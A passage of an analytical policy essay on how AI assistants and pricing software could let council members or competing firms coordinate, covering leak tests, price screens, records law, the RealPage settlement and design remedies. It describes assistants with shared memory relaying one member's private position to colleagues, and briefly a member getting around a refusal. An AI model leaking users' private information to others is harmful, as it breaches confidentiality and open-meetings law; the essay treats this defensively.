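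Some deletion is also lawful. North Carolina lets officials destroy many drafts and working papers after they approve the final document, unless someone needs the earlier material to support its conclusions. MRSC thinks local governments in Washington State most likely do not have to keep standalone prompts, because these are similar to internet browsing histories, which the state lets them delete. Similarly, according to FedScoop, federal agencies do not have to keep AI material that employees used only for "personal convenience", such as unused search results.

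These rules make sense when someone asks a chatbot to shorten a memo, but they are risky when a chat contains a member's position on a pending vote, because routine deletion could destroy half the evidence of a relay before anyone complains. North Carolina's rules partly address this by basing how long officials must keep a record on its content. A chat in which members settled a budget cut is hard to describe as a mere draft. But the member who decides which chats to keep may also have the most to hide.

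### A direct test for relaying

Investigators can also test, without reading anyone's chats, whether an assistant passes information between users. The test is based on an idea from computer security called noninterference, which holds between two users if nothing one does in private can change what the other sees.

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so a tester has to compare how often each answer appears. If A's private message has no influence on B, then for any two messages x and y,

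P(B's answer | A wrote x) = P(B's answer | A wrote y).

Suppose a tester copies the council's workspace and adds two invented members, A and B. In the first version, A privately tells the assistant that a 5 per cent cut to the library's budget would be tolerable. In the second, A says 12 per cent. B then asks what cut is likely to pass, in the same words both times. The tester keeps the model, the budget files and the standing instructions the same, and erases the assistant's memory between runs. The table shows invented results for two possible designs, with 100 runs of each version.

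| Assistant's memory | B hears "5 per cent" when A wrote 5 | B hears "5 per cent" when A wrote 12 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each member | 41 of 100 | 44 of 100 | 3 points |
| Shared by all members | 62 of 100 | 24 of 100 | 38 points |

With this many runs, chance alone would produce a gap of about 14 points or more in only one test in 20. The 38-point gap is therefore strong evidence that A's private message affected B's answer. The 3-point gap is no evidence of a leak, but it does not rule out a small one. The tester would need roughly 1,500 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a leak that shifted B's answers by 5 points.

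The same test works for pricing software. A tester could change the Harbour's occupancy from 50 to 95 per cent in a copy of the hotels' program, leave everything else unchanged, and see what rate the program recommends to the Park. If the rate rises from $120 to $138, the program is using the Harbour's private bookings. The tester must keep the Harbour's advertised rate fixed, because the Park's software may lawfully respond to public prices. This test could help settle whether Cendyn's software pooled its clients' data.

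The tester needs at least two accounts in the same setup, control over memory and model version, and permission to run the system hundreds of times. A city's technology staff or the vendor could arrange this, but a resident or a hotel guest would probably need a court order. Testing the live system would be a mistake, since the test's invented positions might end up in the memory that real members use.

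Even a well-run test can miss a leak. The assistant may leak A's position only when B asks about colleagues, so the tester has to try many questions. The vendor may also have updated the system since the suspicious vote, in which case the test may not reproduce its earlier behavior. If the vendor trains new models on clients' chats, changing A's latest message will not reveal a leak that came through training. Finding that kind of leak would require comparing models trained with and without A's chats, which only the vendor could realistically do.

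The test also cannot detect coordination that results from giving everyone the same advice. If an assistant with no shared memory tells A, B and C to cut 5 per cent, changing A's message does not affect the advice B gets, so the assistant passes.

### Looking for patterns in prices and bids

Private companies do not have to answer public records requests, so their chats usually become available only through an investigation or a lawsuit that reaches discovery. A statistical screen, which searches prices or bids for patterns that are more common under collusion than under competition, can give investigators a reason to look further.

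**Low price variance** can be a sign of collusion. Competing hotels change their rates as their costs and bookings change, but colluding hotels may avoid changes that the others could mistake for undercutting. Suppose the Station's rates averaged $120 last year, with a standard deviation of $15 (12.5 per cent of the average), and average $145 this year, with a standard deviation of $3 (about 2 per cent). Rates that are higher and much steadier would justify a closer look.

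A screen that looks only for stable prices is better at detecting old-fashioned cartels than coordination through software. A software vendor that sees every client's prices can easily spot undercutting, so its clients have less need to keep prices stable. The screen could therefore miss any coordination through programs like the rent-setting software Calder-Wang and Kim studied, which made rents vary more with demand.

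Investigators can apply a similar screen to bids for contracts. Suppose four builders offer to repair the library's roof for $110,000, $119,000, $120,000 and $120,500. The three losing bids are close together and well above the winning one, which could mean that those three builders agreed to lose. But they may instead have asked the same AI model to estimate the cost.

Investigators can check whether prices changed when firms began using the software. A contract may give the date, or investigators may have to infer it from sudden changes in pricing, as researchers did for German petrol stations. A price rise within weeks after adoption is more suspicious than one that came months before it. It is still weak evidence by itself, because a firm may buy the software just as demand is growing.

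**Comparison with non-users.** Prices at firms that did not buy the software can show how much prices would have risen without it. Suppose hotels using the software raised their average rate from $120 to $141, while similar hotels without it went from $118 to $127. The users' rates rose by $21 and the others' by $9, so market-wide demand does not explain $12 of the users' increase.

That $12 could overstate or understate the software's effect. Hotels that buy pricing software may have better locations or more ambitious managers, and would have raised their rates more even without it. But non-users may have charged more because their competitors did, which would hide part of the effect. Better forecasts could also explain some of the rise. There would be stronger evidence of coordination if rates rose only where neighbouring hotels had also adopted the software, as margins did at the German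 petrol stations.

Screens are less useful for councils, because a council may take only a few important votes a year and routine votes are often unanimous. A short debate before a major decision, like the twenty-minute meeting in Warren County, is a better reason to request records, although members may have little to say because they have read the same staff report.

### Why most flags could be wrong

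A screen that seems accurate can still be wrong about most of the groups it flags. Suppose that 2 per cent of groups coordinate secretly, and that a screen catches 80 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of the others. An investigator who screens 1,000 groups would get the following results:

- Of the 20 groups that coordinate, the screen flags 16 and misses 4.
- Of the 980 groups that do not, it flags 49.

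Only 16 of the 65 flags are right, or about 25 per cent:

(0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.25.

Innocent groups produce most of the flags because there are so many of them. The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common coordination is. If 10 per cent of groups coordinated, about 64 per cent of the groups flagged by the same screen would have coordinated. Nobody knows how common coordination through AI is, so an investigator cannot say how likely it is that a flagged group coordinated.

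A second screen would help if it made different mistakes. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, about 84 per cent of the groups flagged by both would be coordinating, though the pair would miss 7 of the 20 coordinating groups. But two screens that use the same prices will often make the same mistake. For example, a festival that fills every hotel in town could set off both. Chats, contracts or a test of the software would be much better confirmation than another calculation from the same prices.

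A flag should therefore lead to a request for documents, not a fine. American judges would probably treat the flag only as evidence of parallel pricing.

### Telling the three routes apart

Prices and votes can look the same whether an assistant relays messages, pools private data or gives everyone the same advice. The table lists other evidence investigators could use to tell these three cases apart.

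| Evidence | Relaying | Pooling | Common advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two users' chats | One user's position or data appears in the other's answer | The advice fits other users' positions, but no single item is recognisable | Similar questions receive similar answers |
| Retrieval log | The assistant opened another user's private material | It used several users' private material, or figures calculated from it | It opened only the user's own material and sources meant for everyone |
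| Changing one user's private input | The other user's output changes | The other user's output changes, perhaps only slightly | The other user's output does not change |

To check whether an assistant gives different users the same advice, a tester can ask it the same question from several new, unconnected accounts and count how often the answers agree. If it recommends 5 per cent nearly every time, three members could easily have received the same number without any relay. That result would not rule out a relay, since an assistant can relay a colleague's view and still recommend what it would have recommended anyway.

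This technical evidence doesn't show what the users knew or agreed to. Investigators usually have to read what people wrote to find out, for example, whether three hotel managers chose the same software separately or agreed with each other to follow its advice.

### What it costs to read members' chats

A council member's chats may include a resident's medical problem, questions about a legal dispute, or an idea the member dropped a minute later. *Discoverability of AI Data* (Susskind, 2026) describes how a federal judge addressed similar privacy concerns in a copyright case against OpenAI by letting the company remove users' identities before it handed over millions of ChatGPT logs. Anonymity would work less well for a five-member council, because colleagues could probably recognise the author from the opinions, and investigators need to know who wrote each message to count a quorum.

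Reading chats is also expensive. In the same litigation, the judge refused to make the New York Times hand over records of its own AI use. The newspaper would have had to check more than 80,000 entries for privileged material, which the judge estimated would take over 1,300 hours and cost more than $1 million. The judge also found that the records were not relevant to the central issue.

Investigators can avoid some of these drawbacks by running the relaying test first, because it uses only invented positions. If the test reveals a leak, they can check the retrieval log for answers to one member that drew on another's chats, and read only those exchanges. This would leave most private conversations unread, but it would not help if the members had used personal accounts that left no retrieval log for the city to check.

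Members who expect someone to read their chats may also stop asking an assistant basic questions or testing unpopular ideas. That is a good reason to keep a member's chats private when the assistant shares nothing with colleagues. It is a much weaker reason to keep messages private if they reached a quorum, because the public was entitled to hear that discussion.

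## Which designs and rules would prevent it, and what would they cost?

An AI assistant cannot pass on a council member's position if it never had access to that position, so separate memory for each member can stop most relaying. Limits on how a vendor uses its clients' data can stop pooling. Neither measure affects coordination through common advice, which does not depend on sharing information. Both measures have drawbacks, because the tools they restrict also help members prepare for meetings and firms predict demand.

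### Keeping each member's chats apart

The Florida League of Cities advises officials to use AI individually, but this works only if the system keeps their accounts separate. When a member asks a question, an assistant with memory typically searches stored files and past chats, then gives the language model the passages it finds. A safe design first checks who is asking, then searches only that member's own material and the files meant for the whole council. If B asks what cut to the library's budget might pass, the model never receives A's chat about a 5 per cent cut, so no wording of the question can extract it.

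A weaker design gives the model everyone's chats and instructs it to keep them confidential. The model may withhold A's figure but still recommend 5 per cent because of it. A city should ask the vendor which design the assistant uses, and could run the relaying test with invented members before real members use it.

The vendor could undo the separation by training a later model on every member's chats, because A's position could then influence B's answers even though the search never opens A's files. The League suggests a contract clause that stops a vendor from using a city's data to improve models "for any customer other than City". The vendor could still train a model for the city itself, and that model could reveal one member's chats to another. To prevent this, a council would need to add that the vendor may not train any model on members' private chats.

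Separate memory is fairly cheap, but members lose an assistant that could tell them where they agree, and someone must manage the accounts. The League recommends making the city clerk responsible for AI workspaces and logs, including where chats are stored and how staff export them. A clerk who can read every member's chats could also become a go-between, so the system should record each time the clerk opens one.

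### When one person asks for everyone

Separate accounts do not help when one person consults the assistant on behalf of the whole council. Suppose the city manager pastes emails about the library from A, B and C into her own account and asks the assistant to draft a motion that all three would support. The assistant uses only material from her account, so the request passes every access check. But if she sends the draft to the three members and tells them it has the votes, she has done much the same as Furler did in Warren County.

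To prevent this, a council has to control what leaves the manager's account. It could prohibit staff from sending any member a summary of other members' views outside an announced meeting. In a shared workspace, the clerk could keep AI summaries of members' comments turned off until the meeting opens, when residents can see the summaries too.

The rule should not cover views that members have already expressed in public. Otherwise, a member who missed last month's meeting could not ask the assistant what colleagues said there, even though any resident could watch the recording. The rule is easy to break by accident. B could learn roughly where the others stand by reading in a staff memo that a 5 per cent cut "raises the fewest objections", even though the memo names nobody.

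Labels can help staff apply the rule. The system would label each document as public, for staff only or private to one member, and give every answer the strictest label of any document the model received. A memo based on the published budget could go to everyone, but one that also drew on A's email would have to stay with the manager. The software should attach these labels rather than leave it to the language model, which may be wrong about where a sentence came from.

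Strict labels spread quickly, though. Once the manager's assistant has processed one private email, she may be unable to send anything else it writes in that session, and she might retype the text into an unlabeled document. Showing the labels to members can also reveal too much. If B's answer carries the note "based partly on a colleague's private chat", B learns that a colleague has taken a position.

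### Refusals and quorum warnings

A vendor could also stop some deliberate relaying by training or instructing an assistant to refuse requests such as "find out whether B and C would go to 7 per cent". If the assistant explained when refusing that a quorum might be involved, a Texas member who found a way around the refusal would struggle to claim ignorance later.

Refusals can also leak information. If the assistant refuses to discuss colleagues' views only when it has a record of them, B can infer from a refusal that A or C has shared theirs. The assistant should therefore give B the same refusal whether or not anyone has. Even then, refusals are best as a backup to separate memory, because B may get the same information by asking which motion would be easiest to pass.

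A complete ban on assistants relaying members' views would also block some lawful conversations, since in many states two members of a five-member council may discuss council business privately. Woodland and colleagues suggest that social media platforms develop warnings for when a quorum may be deliberating, and an "official" mode for members of public bodies. AI vendors could build similar features. In official mode, the assistant would keep logs and turn off shared memory. For the quorum warning, it would count the council members who had exchanged views on an item and stop the exchange before a third joined.

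The system would count only exchanges that went through it. If A and B agreed on 5 per cent over lunch and B then used the assistant to discuss it with C, the system would count two members when three had taken part. The limit would also have to vary by state, because in Florida even two members are too many. The vendor would also have to keep a record of who had discussed what with whom, and lobbyists would want to see it.

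### Could a council deliberate with AI on a public message board?

A council could make the exchange public instead of blocking it. The Texas Government Code's *Written Electronic Communications Accessible to Public* (2013) already exempts some exchanges on public online message boards from the state's definitions of a meeting and a deliberation. A governmental body can normally have only one such message board, but since September 2025 the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 710* has allowed a city council to let each of its boards and commissions set up its own. The council can authorise this for up to two years at a time, and must have a city employee monitor each new message board. These message boards must also meet all the conditions in the original law.

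The table shows what those conditions would mean for a shared AI workspace.

| Condition in Texas | What the workspace would need |
|---|---|
| Members communicate in writing | Typed prompts and answers, because spoken ones would not qualify |
| The public can view and search the messages | Public access to prompts, comments and drafts as well as the final text |
| Messages appear in real time and stay up for at least 30 days | No private stage for collecting opinions, and no overwriting of earlier drafts |
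| The body owns or controls the message board | A contract that gives the council control of the vendor's system |
| The body displays the board prominently on its main web page, no more than one click away | A clear link from the council's home page |
| Only members and specifically authorised staff use it | An authorised employee to post the assistant's text under their own name and title |
| Nobody votes or takes official action there | No step in which members approve a draft |
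| The body keeps any messages it removes for six years | A way to export and store prompts, answers and old drafts |

A council could meet most of these conditions with fairly ordinary software. The main legal doubt is whether the assistant may post its own answers, since it is neither a member nor an employee. A judge might treat an answer as part of the post by the member who asked for it, but the law is unsettled, so having an employee post the answers is safer.

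The real-time condition would also change how an AI mediator works. The Habermas Machine collects everyone's opinion before it drafts a group statement. On a Texas message board, each opinion would have to appear as soon as a member submitted it, so members who wrote later could copy those who wrote earlier. Members could still criticise the drafts, but ranking the drafts would come close to voting, which Texas prohibits on the board.

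The assistant should use only the message board and public documents. If it also drew on members' private chats, residents would see its answer but not the exchange that shaped it, and the exemption would not cover that exchange. Even a fully public workspace would let residents participate less than a meeting can, because they could read the discussion but not reply.

### What the RealPage settlement allows

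Publicity would only make it easier for rival firms to coordinate, so remedies against pooling restrict the data instead. The Justice Department's settlement with RealPage is a detailed example. A federal judge in North Carolina approved it in May 2026 (Dixon 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). It did not require RealPage to pay damages (*New limits for a rent algorithm*, San Mateo Daily Journal).

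The settlement has separate rules for running the software and for training its models. When the software recommends a rent, it generally may not use nonpublic data from competing landlords. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains that recommendations must be based on the owner's own data and public information, such as advertised rents.

There are two exceptions. If a building has less than two years of its own records and the landlord has nothing comparable, RealPage may use data from another owner's building. The other building must be in a different metropolitan area, and RealPage may not use the same data for competing owners in one area. RealPage may also make limited use of data from market surveys it conducted before 30 September 2024.

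Under the settlement, RealPage may train its models on competitors' nonpublic data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from an active lease. The most common US lease lasts 12 months and only about 7 per cent last longer, so the settlement treats data at least 16 months old as not coming from active leases.

It also limits how finely the models can distinguish between places. RealPage's three existing models, which predict whether a prospective tenant will apply for a flat or a current tenant will renew, are allowed to distinguish between states but not between smaller areas. Future models trained on competitors' data must treat the whole country as one area. Only one model, which predicts whether a tenant will accept a renewal offer, can be trained on competitors' rents.

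Similar terms would stop the three hotels' vendor from using the Harbour's current bookings to recommend a rate to the Park. But a 12-month delay may be too short for hotels, because bookings from last year's festival would be old enough to use and would still predict this year's well. The Justice Department accepts that the right limits depend on the industry.

Other terms concern features that allegedly pushed rents up. RealPage's software calculated a price range from competitors' data and could recommend rents above the range but not below it. Now, if the range for a flat is $1,500 to $1,800 and a landlord allows recommendations up to 5 per cent above it ($1,890), RealPage must give the landlord the option of allowing them down to 5 per cent below it ($1,425). Landlords must set their own limits before the software can accept recommendations automatically. RealPage may not reward landlords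 for accepting a recommendation, make it harder to reject one, or help landlords discuss pricing strategies at its user meetings.

The Justice Department chooses a monitor, subject to the court's approval, and RealPage pays the monitor's costs. The monitor reports annually and serves for three years, which the department can extend by up to 18 months. The department may also inspect the software's code. The settlement lasts seven years, but the department may end it after four. During the first five years, the department may ask the court for further measures if the settlement has not fully remedied the alleged violations.

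### Is the settlement too weak or too strict?

The American Antitrust Institute (2026) argued that the terms leave several gaps. A landlord may still enter what it knows about its competitors into the software, which may use that information to recommend the landlord's rents. In a small market, one landlord could collect and enter several competitors' plans. The settlement prohibits RealPage from showing this information to other landlords or training its models on it, although the Institute thought the training was allowed. The gap is therefore narrower than the Institute suggested, but a landlord could still use the software to set rents based on competitors' private information.

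The Institute also worried about the definition of an "unaffiliated property". On one reading, the settlement would protect only data from landlords who are not RealPage clients, so the software could keep pooling its clients' data. A judge would probably reject this reading, because the Justice Department's explanation contradicts it and RealPage agreed that the court may interpret the terms in light of their purpose, which is to promote competition.

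The objection that RealPage can coordinate rents without private data is harder to answer. The Institute imagines software that recommends a 20 per cent increase to every landlord in a market. Each landlord knows that its competitors have probably received similar advice, so it can safely raise rents by 10 per cent. A flat that rented for $1,500 now rents for $1,650, even though every landlord has rejected the recommended $1,800. Letting landlords reject the advice does not prevent this, and a monitor who checked only acceptance rates would see nothing wrong. The Institute argues that the gap between recommended and actual rents is a better measure of the software's influence.

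Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, likewise told Common Dreams that "fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing". That is true if the landlords have agreed on a price, but using the same public data does not prove that they have.

One term does restrict shared pricing rules. RealPage sometimes creates an artificial supply or demand curve for a building without using private data. It may no longer use the same curve for competing owners in one metropolitan area, because the Justice Department thinks that would align their prices. The department therefore accepts that a shared method can be harmful even when it uses no private data. But the restriction does not cover RealPage's main models, which all clients still share.

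*Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026) reports that the government told the court the settlement fully resolves its concerns. Others saw it as a light penalty. *Rent Price Fixing?* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Morris, Manning & Martin, told landlords they could continue "mostly with business as usual". A lawyer for RealPage said the government had endorsed the legality of the company's "prior and planned product changes", which suggests RealPage had already changed some of its practices.

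The settlement may also be too strict in one respect. The Institute itself points out that software trained on old, statewide data may be worse at predicting when local demand will fall. Some tenants might then lose the larger rent cuts that Calder-Wang and Kim observed when demand was weak. The Institute suspects that RealPage can make up for this with recent public data, such as Zillow's monthly figures. If so, tenants would lose little from less accurate forecasts, but the limits would also restrain the software less.

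The Justice Department's settlement removes private data from the recommendations every landlord receives and leaves competitors' advertised rents visible to all. Keppo and colleagues think their experiments on unequal access to data support this approach, but the experiments hid past prices from one of two AI agents, so they are not a close test of the settlement.

The settlement does not bind the states that sued alongside the federal government. North Carolina's case was still active after the judge approved the settlement, according to WSOC-TV. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states has asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal settlement makes their claims moot.

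### Making advice less alike

Even perfect data protection would not stop five council members from getting the same recommendation from the same model. They could use different models, but the benefit would depend on how often those models make the same mistakes. Suppose that three of the five members copy AI advisers while two decide for themselves, and that every member and adviser is right 70 per cent of the time. If all three copy the same adviser, the council is right 70 per cent of the time. With three advisers that make independent mistakes, the figure is 84 per cent. If the advisers give identical answers to half of all questions and make independent mistakes on the rest, it is about 77 per cent.

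Buying from different companies would probably bring only part of the possible benefit, because of the shared errors that Kim and colleagues found. It would also make members' chats harder to supervise, because one city-run system with separate memories is easier to test and archive than products from five vendors.

Among competing firms, differences in goals may matter more than differences in model size. Keppo and colleagues suggest that officials reviewing a merger should consider whether it would make the firms' pricing goals, as well as their algorithms, more alike. But firms should not arrange these differences among themselves. If three hotel managers met to decide who would use which vendor, they would be making the kind of joint decision that competition law is meant to prevent.

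Council members could also write down their views before they consult an assistant. The notes would show how many members reached a conclusion independently and how many changed their minds after reading the same advice. Members should not send the notes to one another before the meeting, because that would be an exchange of views among a quorum. They could instead give the notes to the clerk, who would publish them when the debate begins.

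Council members could write down their own views before consulting the AI assistant. This would take little time, but members might become attached to what they had written and ignore good advice, which would lead to worse decisions if the assistant were more accurate than they are. No study appears to have tested this in a real council.

Disclosure is even easier. If B and C tell the meeting that they followed the same model, A will know not to treat their agreement as two independent opinions, and residents can question the model's reasoning. Members should disclose this at the meeting, because if they did so earlier, they might use the model's recommendation to predict one another's votes. Competing hotels should tell a regulator which software they use, but they should not tell each other, because that would be harmful at any time.

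### When strict rules stop members from talking

Members who cannot tell what a rule prohibits may avoid even lawful conversations. Woodland and colleagues, writing for Harvard's Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation, report that Massachusetts officials are unsure whether "liking" a colleague's post counts as communication, and that some have cut back their contact with residents to be safe. A vague ban on "coordinating through AI" could have a similar effect. For example, a part-time council member might stop using an assistant even to understand a 400-page budget. Such a ban would also invite the objection that Texas judges made to the word "circumvent".

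Woodland and colleagues propose a safe harbour under which a social media post made in good faith would not violate the open meetings law. They also suggest changing the law's definitions so that a post aimed at the general public is not deliberation as long as no colleague replies, and a majority who merely see the post are not holding a meeting.

The good-faith rule would protect Bob, the member who forgot that his colleague Sally could see his post, because he meant to address the public. Under the new definition, he would lose his protection as soon as Sally replied, even though he could not control whether she did. The good-faith rule is fairer to Bob, but officials would have to work out what he intended.

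The case for a safe harbour is weaker for AI chats than for public posts, because residents can read the posts. A version for AI could still protect a member whose assistant relayed their view without their knowledge, if the member told the clerk promptly after finding out. The clerk would then publish the exchange before the vote so that residents could read it. This would encourage members to report leaks.

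Virginia may relax its general rules on private conversations between members of public bodies. On 16 November 2026, the state's Freedom of Information Advisory Council recommended letting three members of some public bodies discuss public business privately, instead of two. The limit would stay at two where three members make a quorum, so the change would not affect five-member councils. State legislators would have to approve it. The recommendation would change a basic definition for the first time in the law's 58 years, according to the Virginia Coalition for Open Government's *Transparency News, 11/17/26* (2026). Megan Rhyne, who writes for the coalition, doubted that Virginians who voted in that month's local elections wanted to see less of their representatives' work.

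Allowing three members to talk privately would make it easier for them to prepare and test ideas, but also easier to organise a walking quorum. On a nine-member board with a quorum of five, linking five members takes four private conversations if only two people can attend each (A and B, B and C, C and D, then D and E). If three can attend, it takes only two (A, B and C, then C, D and E). If an assistant relayed views between the groups, C would not need to attend both. Any state that allows larger private conversations therefore has more reason to insist on separate memory.

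### Who should answer for a breach?

It makes sense to hold individual members responsible when they knowingly use an assistant to negotiate with a quorum. But members usually cannot inspect how the assistant's memory works, and it would be unfair to punish them for a leak they had no reason to suspect.

The vendor is better able to prevent such a leak because it controls the design and can test it. If it promised separate memories and then mixed them, it should bear the cost. But it cannot reasonably guarantee that members will follow the open meetings law, since it may not know how many make a quorum or what they have discussed elsewhere.

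The council or its staff choose the product and which features to turn on, so the council should be responsible for an unsafe setup. Fining it is a poor remedy because residents would pay for a violation that kept them out of the discussion. A court could instead require the council to disclose the exchange and reconsider the decision at a public meeting, which neither a fined member nor a vendor could do alone.

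Authorities can divide responsibility between a vendor and its clients, as they did in recent rental cases. Greystar, a client of the vendor RealPage that manages more than 820,000 rental homes, agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Courthouse News.

A proposed federal settlement with Pinnacle, another large apartment manager, would place duties on a client. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), Pinnacle could not use another company's pricing software if it drew on competitors' private data or if its models were trained on other managers' data. This training rule is stricter than the one for RealPage. To use outside software, Pinnacle would need the vendor to certify that the product met these terms, or it would have to accept and pay for a monitor. It would also have to audit its staff every year. Senior employees would have to declare,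 under penalty of perjury, that they had not agreed with another landlord to use a particular product.

When a city buys an assistant, it could ask the vendor to certify that no council member's private chats can influence a colleague's answers, and to let the city test this after every major update. If the vendor refused, the council could still use the assistant during public meetings, where everyone would see what it passed on.
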